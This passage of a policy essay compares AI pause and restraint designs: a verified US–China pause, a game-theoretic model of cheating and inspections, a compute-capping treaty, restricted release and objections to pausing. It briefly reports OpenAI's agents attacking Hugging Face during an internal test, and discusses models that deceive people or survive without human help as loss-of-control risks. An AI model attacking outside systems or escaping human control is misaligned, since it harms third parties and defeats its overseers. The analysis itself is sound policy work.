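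The timing is very uncertain for a real gang, because Gan chose δ for a national rival with its own laboratories. A gang waits for someone to publish a better model and then gets the whole model at once, rather than absorbing a little knowledge every month. The frontier also stays frozen for a gang only if everyone who might publish a better model has stopped.

It is safer to conclude that a pause limits how capable a copied model can be than to predict when a group will get one. The date the pause starts is therefore very important. If the frozen models can't help with the hardest step in making a pathogen, a terrorist group that only copies models won't get that help from them. If they already can, a two-year pause may only delay the group in getting one.

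### A verified pause by the United States and China

Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) stress in *AI 2040* that Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal, is a recommendation and not a prediction. According to ITmedia's Japanese summary, *「AIがもたらす破滅の回避には米中合意が必要」 レポートが描く人類とAIの生存戦略*, the plan has the United States and China agree in 2029 to stop developing new models but keep running existing ones. By 2030 most countries have joined a consortium to manage AI. Models then improve gradually until they match top human experts in 2035, and stay at that level until 2040 while researchers work out how to make stronger ones safe.

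Plan A would hinder outsiders in some ways and help them in others. Inspectors would count chips and audit data centres, making it harder to supply a secret project. The plan would also make all AI research public and let dozens of companies catch up with the frontier. Public research would help rivals check on one another and make it harder for one company to gain too much power, but it would also teach a rogue state how to train models with fewer chips. And by 2035 there would be many copies of models as good as top human experts, and their owners would have to protect these copies from thieves for years.

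Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* says the plan "reads a bit like a fairy tale" because it depends on world leaders putting aside politics and self-interest. Gan's model doesn't assume they will, but it suggests that even a well-designed agreement may not last.

In his main example, Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both keep the agreement, 1.0 if they race, and 3.2 if it cheats successfully. If inspectors discover the cheating in time, both countries return to the race. If the chance of discovery is 32%, the average payoff from cheating is 0.68 × 3.2 + 0.32 × 1.0, or about 2.5, the same as from keeping the agreement. This is deterrence by punishment, which can work even when most cheating would succeed.

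Inspectors have to act before a follower that cheats catches up with the leader. A follower that cheats from the start of the pause needs 12 months. Because both countries keep adding chips during the pause, a follower that starts cheating after one year needs only 8.6 months, and one that starts after two years needs 5.7. With less time to act, inspectors have to look harder, which costs more. After month 18.9, inspections that could deter cheating would cost more than the countries gain from the agreement.

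| What changes in the example | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 18.9 |
| Inspections cost half as much | 31.8 |
| Inspections cost twice as much | Never |
| Both countries do the same safety research and can verify it | 25.5 |
| Computing power doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| The leader would control 60% of what is at stake in a race, instead of half | 2.9 |

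Like the 12-month figure, the dates are not forecasts. Gan says no evidence guides the values he gives to survival and control, and the table shows how much the answer depends on such choices. The direction is more believable than the dates because a growing stock of chips makes it easier to cheat quickly.

The last row of the table also suggests why rogue states are difficult partners. A country that would get a smaller share in a race has less to gain from cooperating, so it is more tempted to cheat. North Korea might expect a very small share, so inspections that deter China could fail to deter North Korea, although North Korea has far fewer chips to cheat with.

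The model does not include criminals or terrorists, and nobody would ask them to sign a pause agreement. A pause would still affect them, because it would stop American and Chinese companies from producing better AI models that they could rent, download or steal.

### A treaty that caps training

In 2025, Aaron Scher and colleagues drafted a treaty that would go further. As Barnett summarises it, governments would ban training runs above a certain amount of computing power and move all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres. They would also track new chips from the factory, restrict research into training powerful models with less computing power, and let other countries check their compliance. People could keep running existing models, which the treaty's supporters don't consider catastrophically dangerous.

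This design acts on rogue states directly because it is meant to control their supply of chips. Barnett thinks diplomatic or economic pressure, or the threat of force, could manage a few states that refuse to comply, unless they have enough untracked chips. The traders in Shenzhen who claim to have sold chips to Russians and Iranians for years are therefore a problem for the treaty, even if no buyer has yet trained a frontier model.

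Monitoring under a treaty would not affect a gang that needs only one server, and registering every such machine would mean watching a great many legitimate owners. The treaty would protect people from gangs mainly by preventing anyone from training a more dangerous model that gangs could obtain.

Barnett lists 15 ways in which governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, and judges how hard each would be to reverse.

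| How hard to reverse | Ways of losing control |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | More efficient training methods; new kinds of AI, or more capability from running models for longer; training a catastrophically dangerous model; releasing one; releasing a model that can survive without human help |
| Difficult | Losing track of existing chips or of new production; training across many small clusters; failed limits on research; public dependence on AI; geopolitical changes |
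| Reversible | Interference with chip monitoring; company lobbying; states refusing inspections; weak deterrence and enforcement |

The distinction matters for actors that copy others' work. Governments that refuse inspections can accept them later, as the Soviet Union eventually did in nuclear treaties, but they can't undo the spread of an efficient training method or recover a model file that thousands of people have downloaded. Barnett would count even training such a model as an almost irreversible loss, because developers routinely make many copies during training and can't reliably prove they deleted them all.

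He infers that governments should act early, since nobody knows where the points of no return are. His first steps are much milder than a halt: he wants governments to track chips, keep chipmaking concentrated in a few countries, and have small buyers rent computing power instead of owning it. The ratings are his own judgements. A critic could also argue that uncertainty about the danger is a reason not to make large sacrifices too soon. But most of these steps would be useful against smugglers even if governments never agreed to a pause.

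### Building stronger models but releasing less

A company can also keep developing models but restrict the finished ones. Alongside its training delay, Anthropic has paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, although it had continued to update Mythos and Fable in the preceding months.

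Restricted release works by slowing diffusion. Gan calculates that halving diffusion would extend the follower's catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, while slowing the follower's own research by a quarter would extend it to 13.5. An outsider that does no research can progress only through diffusion, so restrictions should affect it proportionally more.

Anthropic and OpenAI have already made distillation harder by hiding their models' full reasoning. ChinaTalk reports early evidence from Anthropic that this and other measures cut the data distillers collect by 90% to 99%. But followers can still record the actions a model takes when it writes and tests software, since much of that happens on the customer's computer. Those records would be particularly useful for training a hacking model.

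Restricted release is the weakest of the five designs against loss of control, because the company still builds the dangerous model, which can cause harm before release. OpenAI's agents, for example, attacked Hugging Face during an internal test. Restricted release also depends on good security, because each unreleased model widens the gap between what the public can use and what a thief could steal. A pause, by contrast, prevents new dangers from arising inside companies but leaves criminals with everything they already have. Someone mainly worried about ransomware could therefore reasonably prefer a different design from someone mainly worried about runaway AI.

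### Objections to pausing

Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, argued in 2023 that a pause would probably backfire. She wrote that it would push research underground and into countries with looser rules, and leave safety researchers with only weak models to study. She also expected progress to be faster and more dangerous once the pause ended, because computing power would have accumulated during it.

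Research could move, but the thousands of chips needed for frontier training would be harder to move. Barnett adds that few people can advance the frontier, so rivals might notice if a government recruited many of them for a secret programme. Yet Anthropic warned in June that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos", according to Quartz. Both can be right, because a large data centre is easy to see but what its chips are doing is not, and every efficiency improvement shrinks the data centre needed. Barnett therefore thinks a restriction lasting more than a few months would also need limits on research, which would be hard to enforce if researchers moved to uncooperative countries. Belrose's objection grows stronger the longer a pause lasts.

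Her point about weak models applies less now than it did in 2023. Amodei agrees that a pause made little sense then, because models couldn't yet act coherently in the world or deceive people in serious ways. He says we can learn plenty from current models about what can go wrong. Her concern about accumulated computing power remains, and Gan's model has the same feature. A pause could reduce this problem by limiting new chips as well as training, but that would cost the companies that make and use chips much more.

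The most common objection to a pause, which Amodei shares, is that authoritarian rivals would overtake the United States. Mowshowitz replies on thezvi that the American lead is larger than Amodei suggests and that there are ways to manage this risk. He would like Amodei to say whether he would want a pause that included everyone. Amodei might still oppose one, because his other reasons for rejecting a pause, that AI has great benefits and that companies can build it safely, do not depend on China.

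No gang or terrorist group could overtake the leading AI developers if they paused or slowed down, and North Korea is not close. But a pause or slowdown could still help them if it let a Chinese company take the lead and that company kept publishing its weights. Criminals would then get the best model in the world as soon as it came out. The company might stop publishing, as Z.ai briefly did when its model became unusually good at hacking, but nobody can count on that.

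Restraint also can't recall models that people have already downloaded. Barnett accepts this, which is why he wants restrictions before anyone trains a catastrophically dangerous model. A pause would at least give defenders time to prepare for a known set of models, but those models can become more useful without retraining. People can run them for longer on each problem or write better software to direct them, as hackers did in 2026. The frozen level in the equation above would therefore rise slowly, and defenders would have to improve faster than the attackers' tools.

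### What Trump and Beijing have said

Neither government has endorsed a pause. President Trump attacked Amodei's call for a slowdown, though NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* points out that the two men agree on keeping China from catching up. They differ on how to do it. Amodei wants strict limits on chip exports, a crackdown on smuggling, and action against unauthorised distillation. Trump has reopened some chip sales, and by mid-September his administration had not imposed sanctions on Chinese companies over distillation. One reason for caution is that China could restrict exports of rare earths, metals that American manufacturers need for missiles and drones.

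Beijing dismissed the American companies' appeals but says it wants international cooperation. According to Semafor, China's top diplomat spoke in mid-2026 of "accelerating the establishment of a global AI cooperation organization". Such an organisation could host talks about safety, but it would also give Beijing more influence over the rules, and joining it would not commit China to slowing down.

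Worries about catastrophic risk put AI at the top of the agenda as Trump and President Xi Jinping prepared to meet in September, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). The White House then took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. A hotline would not slow AI development, but it could help each government distinguish an accident or a criminal attack from an attack by the other.

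An agreement to keep dangerous models away from criminals and terrorists might be easier to reach than a pause, because the United States and China could keep competing with each other. Washington and Moscow made a similar agreement about their allies' nuclear plans. Chinese companies would still have to give something up. 80,000 Hours credits free downloads with making Chinese models popular around the world, and a ban on publishing the most dangerous ones would remove part of that appeal.
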